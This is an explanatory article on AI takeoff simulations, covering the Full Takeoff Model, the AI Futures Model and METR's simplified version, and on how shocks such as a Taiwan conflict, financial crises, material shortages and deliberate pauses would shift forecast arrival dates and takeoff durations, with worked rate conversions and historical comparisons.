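# How delaying shocks change the dates and durations of simulated AI takeoffs

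## What a takeoff simulation produces and which disruptions it already includes

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a modest share of the world's intellectual work to doing all of it and, by some definitions, on to abilities far beyond any human's. A takeoff model is a computer simulation of that period. Forecasters use these models to estimate when AI will reach a given level and how long the final stretch before that level will last. The models account for chips, algorithms and researchers, but mostly omit wars, blockades, financial crises and government-ordered pauses, any of which could delay AI for years.

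A shock is a sudden event, outside the model, that changes the pace of AI progress. Forecasters can add shocks to an existing forecast, but forecasts differ in how much disruption they already include, sometimes without the forecaster having noticed.

The arrival date of a simulated future is the date it reaches a stated level of AI capability, by default the end of takeoff. Takeoff duration is the time between a start milestone and an end milestone. Each modeling team chooses its own pair of milestones, so a duration means little unless both are named.

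### How chips and researchers turn into a date

The best-documented early example is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023 in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its forecast dates are now outdated, but later models use much of the same logic. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they prioritized it.

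Davidson measures the distance between those two points in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If better algorithms let the same chips do twice as much, effective compute doubles although nobody has bought a chip. For the largest training run in the world it is a product of three numbers:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

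Davidson's best guess was that the 100% system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the 20% system. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. If human researchers and investors alone push the three numbers up, effective compute grows by roughly half an order of magnitude per year, so closing the gap would take about eight years.

In these models, automation also speeds up the research that leads to more automation. Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in a research lab. The humans can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. If AI labor is plentiful, output rises further, until the remaining human tasks limit it. Under Davidson's guess about how strong that limit is, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. That is a factor of 2 to 8 for half the tasks and 4 to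 64 for three quarters of them. More research output leads to better algorithms and chips, which increase effective compute, which allows more tasks to be automated. When Davidson modeled human investment in more detail, takeoff lasted about 12 years without automation and about five years with it.

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so a single simulation is not very informative. Davidson gave each parameter a range, drew values at random from the ranges, ran the simulation, and repeated this many times (a Monte Carlo analysis). Each run produces one possible future, and a baseline run is one with no shocks added. Takeoff took 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs, 2.9 years or less in half, and more than 12.5 years in a tenth. These figures count only runs that reach full automation by 2100, so they exclude the slowest futures.

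The median arrival date in the report was 2043. Another version of the model, in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, had a median arrival date of 2045 and a median takeoff duration of 3.6 years. Both dates look late today because computing power and algorithms grew faster than in Davidson's inputs.

The model that most current debate refers to is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group behind it is a small forecasting organization, and it reports that the Full Takeoff Model, fed with newer data, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Its own model follows AI research inside a leading company through three stages:

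- The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
- The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best humans at "research taste", meaning the judgment to choose good experiments and learn from them.
- In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. It passes the point of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and may go on to superintelligence.

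Users of the model can and do measure the duration between any two of these milestones, so a "one-year takeoff" from automated coder to superintelligence is a different claim from a one-year takeoff in Davidson's sense.

The group originally estimated the date of the first milestone by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Since August 2026, the group has also used company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

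The full model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) strips it down to eight, and in that form the loop fits on three lines. Write C for computing power, S for the efficiency of algorithms, L for human research labor, and f for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

rate of change of S = research output × S^(1 − β)

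f = a curve that rises with log(C × S) and flattens toward 100%

Humans work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so when f reaches 90%, each remaining task gets ten times the labor. The exponents α and ζ reflect that doubling the labor or the chips does not double the output. β represents ideas getting harder to find, so a larger β means that each further percentage gain in S requires more research. A higher S raises effective compute, C × S, which raises f, and the calculation then repeats from the top line.

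The modeler sets C and L in advance, as a year-by-year schedule, rather than calculating them in the loop. In METR's version, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The schedule includes no interruptions, such as a chip embargo would cause.

### The distributions, and why they lean late

In August 2026 the project's three forecasters gave these dates for an automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The figures combine the model's output with each forecaster's corrections. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

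| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | From 10% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | 10 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Brendan Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | 2 years | 21 years |
| Eli Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | 2 years 7 months | 40 years 9 months |

The three have nearly the same early end, but their late ends are forty years apart. In each row, the late half is much longer than the early half. This is called right skew, and the late end is called the right tail. All of this skew is present before anyone adds a war to the simulation.

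Part of the skew arises because takeoff time is distance divided by speed. Davidson's rough calculation used a distance of four factors of ten and a speed of half a factor of ten per year, which gives eight years. If the true speed is double that, takeoff takes four years, and if it is half, takeoff takes sixteen. Overestimating the speed by a factor of two therefore hides eight extra years, while underestimating it by the same factor hides a saving of only four. A forecast made today also can't put the arrival earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late it can be.

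The input schedule further stretches the late tail of arrival dates. After 2029, METR has the yearly growth of computing power fall from twofold toward 1.25-fold by 2058, roughly following the AI Futures Model's schedule. Chips alone add a factor of ten in 2.4 years at 2.6-fold growth, but take a little over ten years to do so at 1.25-fold growth. Progress therefore slows in runs that have not arrived by about 2030.

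A few parameters also have very large effects on the dates. METR found that changing just one, which sets whether each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR considered this a flaw in relying on task length, and the project later switched to giving coding uplift the most weight, partly to address that flaw. Lifland's 2070 figure suggests that the long tail of late dates remained after the switch.

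Skewed forecasts are easy to misread. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story of takeoff, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. They eventually added a note to the page to say so.

The story format has a related weakness, which Lifland described on a podcast about AI safety research, AXRP's *50* (2026). If wild events have a 3% chance of happening in any month, an author who always writes down the most likely outcome for the month will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event is about 31% over a year and 84% over five years. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* had probably included too few of them. A simulation avoids this problem for everything that has a parameter, since the random draws include unlikely values, but it leaves out events with no parameter in every run.

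Takeoffs that start earlier also tend to be shorter. The project looked at how long each doubling of AI's research speedup takes relative to the one before, counting only improvements in research taste. Each doubling took less than 0.7 times as long as the last, which makes takeoff explosive, in 17% of all runs and 35% of the runs that reached superhuman coding in 2027. The same favorable parameters that bring the start forward also shorten the takeoff. In Davidson's model too, when advanced AI is easy to build, it comes early and takeoff is short.

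Kokotajlo was not sure the pattern is real. If AI comes late, huge numbers of chips will have piled up by then, and whatever method finally works could improve very fast on them. An overhang like this occurs when an input accumulates while something else holds back progress, then speeds progress up once that constraint is gone.

These distributions shift quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. By August it was November 2027. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The project converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive version, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

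The project responded to the new estimate by reusing its existing runs. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) excluded the runs that did not match the estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now consider it likely that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update but thought it was too large, and he put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

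The project's own November numbers still leave a 35% to 65% chance that the broader milestone comes in 2028 or later. Shocks have the most time to act in those later futures, but the simulation is also least trustworthy there. When the project introduced the model, it acknowledged that it runs simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but that reality is more likely to depart drastically from them the further they extrapolate.

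### What the baseline assumes

The first step in adding shocks is a dull one: read the small print and find out which world the forecast describes.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed what the dates in its AI Futures Model mean. All its forecasts from then on are conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". The project admitted it had never made clear whether its dates were for when AI milestones will actually appear or for when they would appear if no government stepped in to slow things down. The supplementary materials implied that the forecasters were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about the question, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. The project chose the new condition because it considered this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

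The August baseline contains no pause, which makes it easier to add one. The older forecasts are a worse starting point because some but not all of them included a discount for slowdowns, and nobody outside the group can tell how large it was.

It is still not entirely clear which disruptions the new August condition excludes. The project's example is government intervention, but a blockade that cuts off the supply of chips changes what is technically feasible, so a strict reading could allow for one. The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which a war over some unrelated matter would not violate. The methods are a better guide than the wording, since the November forecasters extrapolated recent trends and filtered existing runs, and neither procedure includes a war. Both forecasts are best read as shock-free, though readers have to infer this. In *Taiwan war timelines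 might be shorter than AI timelines*, one critic complained that forecasters do not flag leaving out a war over Taiwan.

Davidson's simulation and personal probabilities also differ in which disruptions they include. The simulation leaves out lags in deploying AI, along with other delays. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye, partly for lags and partly for sudden jumps that the model could not represent. The median takeoff duration rose only from 2.9 years to 3, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave a 40% chance that takeoff lasts more than five years, partly because people may grow worried about AI and deliberately slow down. Adding a deliberate pause to that 40% estimate therefore counts the pause twice, whereas adding one to the simulated runs does not.

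Brendan Halstead's August forecast is a recent example of correcting a model's output by hand. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80% to allow for unknown trouble. Halstead also changed the takeoff lengths. The lower figures stretch the right tail most, since they raise the chance of arrival after January 2030 by a third, from 30% to 40%, and roughly double the chance of arrival after January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%.

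Halstead listed several reasons for the correction, and they do not all move the date in the same direction. Spending on AI hardware looked stronger than the model's inputs, which should bring the date forward. Difficulty in making AI systems reliable and well-aligned might become a bottleneck and push it back. Halstead grouped the rest under "other unknown unknowns", with no breakdown. These should not include government pauses, since the forecast is conditional on technically feasible speed, but they might include a chip shortage. It is safer to add shocks to the model's raw runs, which gave 70% and nearly 90%, and to compare the result with the corrected figures as a separate opinion.

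### Disruptions hidden in the trend

Shocks can also enter a baseline through the data. Forecasters estimate the pace of AI progress from past years, so a trend fitted to the period from 2019 to 2026 already includes any slowdown caused by the pandemic, the worldwide chip shortage and several rounds of export controls.

Suppose, for illustration, that past disruptions cost half a year of progress during the seven years over which the trend was measured. The measured trend then runs at 6.5/7, or about 93%, of the undisturbed pace. A milestone that would take ten years without disruptions is therefore forecast to take 10.8 years. The forecast already includes 0.8 years of delay, even though the modeler has not entered any shocks. A modeler who then adds pandemics and chip shortages at their historical frequency counts them twice.

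Halstead faced the same issue with the reliability bottleneck. Poor judgment and unreliable behavior in AI systems have already been limiting how much they speed up programmers, so a trend fitted to the measured speedup should already include that effect. A further correction would be justified only if these problems limited the speedup more than they have so far. Similarly, a shock should be added to the simulation if the fitted period contained nothing of its kind, such as the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, or if the forecaster expects it to happen more often or do more damage than it did in that period. For any other shock, the modeler should first remove the past disruptions from the trend and then add shocks back at their full rate.

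How much double-counting matters depends on the length of the fitted period. If major shocks come at 5% a year, a seven-year period has about a 30% chance of containing at least one. But the AI Futures forecasters base their estimate of how fast coding uplift is growing partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees that span seven months, a period with only about a 3% chance of containing such a shock. A trend fitted to so short a period very probably includes no major shocks. For rare, large shocks, double-counting is then a minor risk, and leaving them out altogether is a larger one.

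### Five runs to work with

Thousands of runs are hard to follow, so this example uses five equally likely ones, with the present as year 0. The numbers are not estimates, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

| Run | Takeoff starts | Takeoff duration | Takeoff ends (arrival date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | year 1 | 0.5 years | year 1.5 |
| B | year 2 | 1 year | year 3 |
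| C | year 4 | 2 years | year 6 |
| D | year 8 | 4 years | year 12 |
| E | year 16 | 8 years | year 24 |

The set reproduces two features of the real distributions. First, its arrival dates are skewed late, with a median of year 6 but an average of year 9.3 because of run E. Second, runs that start early also finish quickly. If a fast takeoff is defined as lasting at most a year, runs A and B qualify, so the probability of a fast takeoff is 40%. If a slow takeoff is defined as lasting more than five years, only run E qualifies, so the probability of a slow takeoff is 20%.

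The shock rate is λ = 0.05 per year of running progress, or one shock every twenty years on average. Each shock stops progress completely for three years, after which the run resumes exactly where it left off. No new shock begins during a stop.

The remaining time of a run, R, is how long it would still need to reach the end of takeoff if no shock struck. At year 0, R equals the arrival date in the table, so it is 1.5 years for run A and 24 for run E. R falls by one year per year while progress continues and stays constant during a stop. If a shock stops run C from year 5 to year 8, R stays at one year throughout the stop. Takeoff then ends at year 9 instead of year 6, a delay of three years.

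## Estimating how often shocks strike and how long they hold AI up

The five-run example uses round numbers for the shock rate and the length of a stop, but a real forecast needs numbers based on some evidence. Most of the evidence on rates comes from forecasts of wars and crises. These usually give the odds over a period, such as 14% in the next five years, so the modeler has to convert them to a yearly rate.

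### From odds to a yearly rate

If shocks arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of getting through T years without one is e^(−λT). The chance p of at least one shock is the remainder, 1 − e^(−λT). Solving for λ gives:

λ = −ln(1 − p) / T

The 14% is the median of six superforecasters' answers, reported by UnHerd (2021). These forecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests, put the chance of a significant conflict between China and Taiwan within five years at between 8% and 23%. The median leaves an 86% chance of no conflict, so the rate is −ln(0.86)/5 = 0.030, or 3.0% a year. The lowest and highest forecasts convert to 1.7% and 5.2% a year.

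Dividing 14% by five gives 2.8%, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut is inaccurate when the odds are high. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a companion question to *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) covers a full-scale blockade. In November 2025, forecasters put the chance of a blockade before 2035 at 70%. Dividing by the 9.1 years that remained gives 7.7% a year, while the formula gives 13%. Division understates the rate more as the odds rise, because the chance of at least one blockade can't exceed 100%, however high the rate.

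Rates are also easier to combine than odds. If two kinds of shock are independent, their rates add, so 3% a year and 4% a year make 7% a year.

### Counting one war once

A Taiwan crisis would probably come in stages, so the stages are not independent. China's coast guard might first inspect or turn back ships, a step analysts call a quarantine. The navy might then impose a blockade, and the army might eventually land.

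Suppose that a crisis begins at a rate of 12% a year. Half of these crises end as quarantines that leave chip exports alone. The other half become blockades that cut the exports off, and half of the blockades lead to an invasion. Forecasters who answered a separate question about each stage would correctly give rates of 12%, 6% and 3%. A modeler who entered all three as separate shocks would get a combined rate of 21% a year, although chip exports stop at a rate of only 6% a year. It is better to count the crisis once, when it starts to delay AI, and to let its severity determine the length of the delay. Here, half of the shocks would be blockades without an invasion, and the other half would include an invasion and cause longer delays.

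In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger multiply a similar chain of probabilities. They start from a forecast by about 800 people, which gives a 37% chance of an invasion of Taiwan within ten years. They then assume a 50% chance that the United States joins the war and a 5% chance that such a war turns nuclear, which gives a 0.9% chance of nuclear war over Taiwan. The 37% converts to a rate of 4.6% a year. American involvement would make half of those invasions worse but would not add any, so counting the US–China war as a second shock would raise the rate to 6.9%, which is 50% too high.

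Economic crises have the same problem. *A Typology of Economic Shocks and Applications for Macroeconomic Analysis* (Zhang, Giambertoni and colleagues, 2026) sorts economic shocks into 20 types and applies them to the recessions of 2007–2009 and 2020. The first began as a financial crisis and the second as a health crisis, but each set off many other types of shock. The paper counts the governments' emergency responses among these shocks. Giving each of the 20 types its own rate would therefore count the 2007–2009 recession several times.

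### The odds of losing Taiwan's chips

Taiwan matters to AI mainly because of TSMC, which manufactures chips designed by Nvidia and others. Yadav and Reason, who studied how Taiwan might protect its chip industry, put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at nearly 90%.

Several groups have published odds of a conflict over Taiwan. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* collects crowd forecasts, including one on any invasion, blockade or attack on the main island. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* is a play-money betting market. *Taiwan*, a briefing by the consultancy Continuum Economics, covers invasion and full blockade together, and a later briefing from the firm raises the odds of a quarantine. The last column applies the formula to each forecast.

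| Forecast | Event | Odds | Window | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnHerd, July 2021 | Significant conflict | 14% | 5 years | 3.0% |
| McGuire and Ottinger | Invasion | 37% | 10 years | 4.6% |
| casens, November 2025 | Full-scale invasion | 10% | 2.1 years | 5.0% |
| Companion question, November 2025 | Full-scale blockade | 40% | 4.1 years | 12% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack | 1% | 6 months | 2.0% |
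| Manifold, May 2026 | Full-scale invasion | 32% | 3.6 years | 11% |
| Continuum Economics | Invasion or full blockade | 5–10% | 1 year (2027) | 5.1–10.5% |
| Continuum Economics, later briefing | Full quarantine | 20% | 2 years (2027–28) | 11% |

These rates differ by a factor of six, partly because they cover different events. The Manifold market requires at least 1,000 Chinese troops on Taiwan, so a blockade that stopped every chip shipment for a year would not count. A quarantine might not stop any chips. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's customers and suppliers that shipments to and from its factories are safe, along with the coal and gas for the power plants that supply them. China also buys chips from TSMC, so it would have a reason to keep this promise.

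Another part of the spread comes from the forecasts covering different periods. In late 2025, one crowd put the chance of any attack within six months at 1%, and another put the chance of a blockade by 2030 at 40%. Both can be right if most of the risk lies in later years, as more recent evidence suggests. ICDS's *Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (2026), from an Estonian defense institute, found in March that the threat seemed lower than a few months earlier, citing changes in China's military leadership and in Taiwanese politics. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reported in October that US officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely. China's military is behind schedule, and Beijing is waiting for Taiwan's election in January 2028. It may consider force after that if the pro-independence party wins again.

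A constant rate can't represent this, but the formula still works if the sum of the yearly rates replaces λT. A reasonable reading of the evidence is a 2% yearly rate of losing Taiwan's chips until January 2028 and 5% after that. From December 2026 to the end of 2030, the rates add up to about 0.17, giving a 16% chance of at least one such shock. Both rates are judgments based on other people's judgments. The superforecasters' five-year window closed in mid-2026 without a war, but their forecast implied an 86% chance of that outcome, so it is weak evidence of whether they were right. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed a decade of forecasts and found that many experts expect China to use some kind of force within ten years, while forecasters still rate the overall risk of war as low.

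The modeler also has to decide whether the rate depends on AI progress. In the Hoover Institution's *Taiwan* (2026), the China analyst Bonnie Glaser argues that Beijing's interest in TSMC does not drive its decisions on Taiwan. If she is right, the modeler can use the same schedule of rates in every run, however fast AI advances. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* allows that rapid AI progress could change China's decision about whether and when to invade. Glaser's view seems the safer default for the next few years, but less so in runs where AI is already transforming armies.

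### How long the chips would be gone

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* includes two estimates of the damage. One is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second is nine times as long as the first, largely because the two measure different things.

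Twenty months is how long rival companies would need to catch up with TSMC, assuming Samsung and Intel still have working factories and can get machines and materials. Even then, a rival that can make a chip as good as TSMC's might make far fewer of them. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* says that chip designers without factories buy more than 80% of their chips from TSMC, and argues that TSMC's new Arizona site could not supply the same volume.

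The 15-year figure originated in a 2022 discussion of the semiconductor supply chain and is based on much worse conditions outside Taiwan. In that scenario, war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's whole chip industry. Samsung's and Intel's factories also stall because they depend on Taiwanese inputs that would take years to replace. Replacing the lost industry costs trillions of dollars. Optimistically, new factories could be built within a few years, but without TSMC's engineers they would produce too many faulty chips, and the world would be at least a decade behind.

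The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on whether factories elsewhere can run without Taiwan. An estimate of 20 months is far too short if they can't, but 15 years is far too long for AI if they can, because AI companies need only a small part of the world's chips and can outbid almost every other buyer. The 15-year estimate also predates TSMC's production in Arizona, which began in late 2024 and gives the United States at least some of the company's machines and trained staff.

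If Samsung can keep working, restoring chip production to its old level would plausibly take a few years. Nvidia would first have to bid for space in Samsung's factories, and Samsung would have to get out of contracts with existing customers. Engineers would then have to adapt the chip designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and reduce the share of faulty chips. Returning to the old volume would also require new factories, which investors might hesitate to fund while the war could still spread. An optimist could reply that Samsung is only about one generation behind TSMC and has made Nvidia processors before.

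The answer also depends on when the war comes. In 2023, it was reasonable to expect Apple to outbid Nvidia for scarce factory space, because Apple earned so much more. By late 2025, Nvidia's quarterly profit was larger than Apple's, so AI chips would now probably be among the first to get space. But if the AI boom continues until Nvidia's orders fill Samsung's factories too, production will have no spare capacity to move to. A later war could then do more damage than an earlier one, even though the industry would be much bigger.

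Training costs give another estimate of the delay. Yadav and Reason suggest that training a leading AI model on older chips would cost up to 10 or 20 times as much as on the newest ones. On METR's schedule, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, so a tenfold loss sets it back by 2.4 years and a twentyfold loss by 3.1 years. This estimate is rough, since companies would also keep the new chips they already own. It is between the other two estimates, though much closer to 20 months than to 15 years.

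Three years is a reasonable central guess for how long growth in computing power would stop. The range runs from about one year, for a blockade that leaves the factories and their engineers unharmed, to ten years, for an invasion, in which sabotage alone could stop production. Yadav and Reason think Taiwan is unlikely to blow up its own factories, but they find quiet damage to key machines more credible. The machines need constant attention and might not work for even a day without skilled staff.

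A three-year stop in chip growth would set AI back by less than three years if algorithms kept improving. If chips account for half of the growth in effective compute, the loss is one and a half years of progress. The loss is greater if researchers need more chips to test new algorithms, as the takeoff models assume, but it can't exceed three years unless existing chips are lost too or growth resumes more slowly. A war might also lead governments to mobilize for AI, which would reduce the delay.

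### Financial crises and a collapse in AI investment

Past crises give some reason to think that the next one would barely slow AI. American companies cut their research spending by only about 3% in 2009. Intel moved to its next generation of chips in early 2010, keeping to its normal pace of about two years per generation. The researchers who would soon make deep learning famous worked through the crisis on university budgets, and in 2012 a team in Toronto trained its breakthrough image-recognition system on two gaming processors. AI models also kept growing after the pandemic recession of 2020.

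But those researchers needed very little money. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, cost several million dollars to train in 2020. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, a large share of it on data centers and chips. A crisis can therefore stop new data centers from being built even if professors keep working.

A crisis can delay the growth of a company's computing power even if the company never switches off a chip. Suppose its stock of computing power has grown from 1.0 to 2.6 units over the past year, so it has just bought 1.6 units. A crisis then halves its purchases to 0.8 units a year for two years. The stock still rises to 4.2 units, but at the old growth rate it would have reached that level in six months, so the slump has delayed growth by a year and a half. Even holding purchases steady at 1.6 units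 a year for those two years would have delayed it by almost 1.2 years. Both figures ignore falling chip prices, which would make the delays shorter.

The dot-com crash is a better precedent for this than 2008, since investors had put huge sums into one technology and then changed their minds. Worldwide chip sales fell about a third in 2001 and did not pass their 2000 level until 2004. In 2009 they fell about 9%, then reached a new high in 2010. Measured this way, the shortfall lasts one to three years.

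AI itself might be delayed by less. Data centers keep running after their owners go bankrupt, and a buyer may get them cheaply. The largest technology companies can pay for a good part of their construction from profits. Algorithms would also keep improving, though perhaps more slowly with fewer chips for experiments. Allowing for all this, a severe collapse in AI investment might delay frontier AI by six months to a year and a half.

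The 46 years from 1980 to 2025 contain two crises of roughly the right kind, the dot-com crash and the crash of 2008, which gives a historical rate λ of 2/46, or 4.3% a year. With only two events, this estimate is very uncertain. The usual 90% confidence range for a count of two runs from 0.36 to 6.3 expected events, or 0.8% to 14% a year. Today's concentration of investment in AI is a reason to use a rate above the historical average, while the profits of the main investors are a reason to use a lower one. Keeping 4% is reasonable as long as the wide range is reported with it.

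### Energy and materials

Chip factories need a steady supply of electricity, very pure gases and specialized chemicals. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and can store only about two weeks' worth of natural gas, so a long interruption of shipping could stop its factories even without an attack on the island. An interruption caused by China is part of the Taiwan shock and doesn't need a separate rate, but one caused by a war in the Persian Gulf is a separate event.

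The 2026 Gulf war raised this concern. Zuhair warned in *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a Black Swan for Chips* that American technology companies were exposed through their suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, and that everyone in the AI race would feel the effects if the conflict deepened. Zuhair did not measure any loss of chips or data centers. AI progress did not visibly slow that year, and METR estimated that autumn that Anthropic's had sped up. This makes a large immediate effect unlikely, though the war could still have delayed construction projects, which would affect AI only later.

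Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine gives a cleaner test. Before the war, Ukraine produced about half of the neon that chipmakers use in the lasers that print circuits. Its two main producers shut down within weeks of the invasion and prices soared, but chip factories worldwide kept running on stored neon, recycling and other suppliers. Losing a material does the most harm when nobody has stocks or substitutes, and chipmakers have learned to keep both.

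In the roughly 39 years since TSMC's founding in 1987, no shortage of energy or materials has halted most of the world's advanced chip production, but the risk could still be above zero. If the chance of such a halt were 1.8% a year, there would be an even chance of seeing none in 39 years. At 7.7% a year, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%, so higher rates are hard to believe. A guess of 1% to 2% a year for a severe cut-off fits the record. The effect on frontier AI would probably last months, because nobody would have to rebuild the factories.

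### Deliberate pauses

A pause in AI development lasts as long as the people in charge want it to, whereas a war lasts until the armies stop and a chip shortage lasts until factories catch up. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped.

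Three pauses in work on other technologies lasted from about seven months to just over three years. In July 1974 biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combine DNA from different species, and they held it until a conference the following February. The United States stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held back from nuclear tests from November 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began testing again. This range covers only cases in which a pause actually happened. The nuclear case is the closest to AI in one respect, because a single rival could end the pause for everyone.

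The modeler can't estimate the rate of pauses from these cases. The rate should rise as AI becomes more visibly powerful, so the modeler can tie it to milestones within each run. Suppose it is 1% a year before takeoff starts and 10% a year during takeoff. Run A of the worked example spends one year before takeoff and half a year in it. Adding up the rate over that time gives 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, or a 5.8% chance of a pause. Run E spends 16 years before takeoff and 8 years in it, which gives 0.96, or a 62% chance. If the higher rate were tied to the calendar instead and began in year 4, it would start after run A's takeoff had ended, even though run A's AI advances fastest and might alarm people most.

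The tenfold rise in the rate is a guess. Frightening incidents would create support for a pause, but governments and companies would also have more to gain from continuing as the end came closer. In run A they would have only six months to agree on a pause. A pause in one country would delay AI less than a worldwide one, because the arrival date depends on whoever is still working.

### Did past disruptions slow AI down?

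A pandemic, a worldwide chip shortage and the first broad US controls on AI chip exports to China all occurred between 2020 and 2023. If disruptions of this size delay frontier AI, the computing power used for its training runs should have grown more slowly in that period. In the years before and after, the computing power used for the largest runs grew roughly four- to fivefold a year. This is faster than the 2.6-fold growth in METR's schedule, partly because labs used a larger share of their chips for a single run and trained for longer.

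GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, during the first lockdowns, but OpenAI had done most of the work before the pandemic, so later models are a better test of the pandemic's effect. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴, about eight times as many. At 4.5-fold growth a year, training compute would have grown about eighteenfold over those 23 months, so PaLM was roughly half a year behind the trend. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which put it about half a year ahead.

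There may have been a lull in 2021, and the pandemic may have caused it. But GPT-3 was also unusually large for its time, and other companies took a while to follow. A handful of giant training runs can't reveal a delay of less than about half a year, because the runs often stray that far from the trend. They do make a delay of two or three years very hard to believe.

The chip shortage did far more damage to carmakers than to AI laboratories. Goldman Sachs counted 169 affected industries and expected the shortage to reduce economic growth by 0.5 to 1%. Most of the missing parts were cheap or specialized, such as display controllers, and advanced processors were less affected. Nvidia's data center sales more than doubled during the shortage, from $6.7 billion in the year to January 2021 to $15 billion in the year to January 2023.

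Export controls are a more direct test, since they targeted the most advanced chips. Before they began in October 2022, Chinese companies were catching up in computing power. Yadav and Reason note that Inspur's Yuan 1.0, which appeared in 2021, used slightly more of it than GPT-3. At the end of 2024, more than two years after the controls began, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, only a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Even so, V3 performed about as well as much more expensive American models, because DeepSeek had found ways to do more with each chip.

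The controls therefore seem to have limited DeepSeek's computing power more than its models' abilities. Chinese companies also had warning of the controls and could use loopholes in them. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on a slightly weakened processor that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. A war over Taiwan would make adapting much harder. The controls also did not restrict the American laboratories at the frontier, whose progress sets the arrival date in most takeoff models, so they may have changed China's position in the race without changing that date.

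Economic damage is a poor guide to how much a shock delays AI. The US economy shrank by about 2% in 2020, but frontier AI lost at most half a year. Zhang and colleagues count a change of half a percentage point in economic growth as a shock. Many events of that size would not delay AI at all, so a modeler who took the rate of shocks from a list of them would add far too many delays. By contrast, a fire or sabotage that closed a few critical factories might barely affect national statistics but delay AI by a year.

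None of these past disruptions cut off most of the world's advanced chips, so the most important row in the table below depends on forecasts and reasoning alone. "Measured" means the number comes from past events, even if there were very few. All the delays in the last column are guesses.

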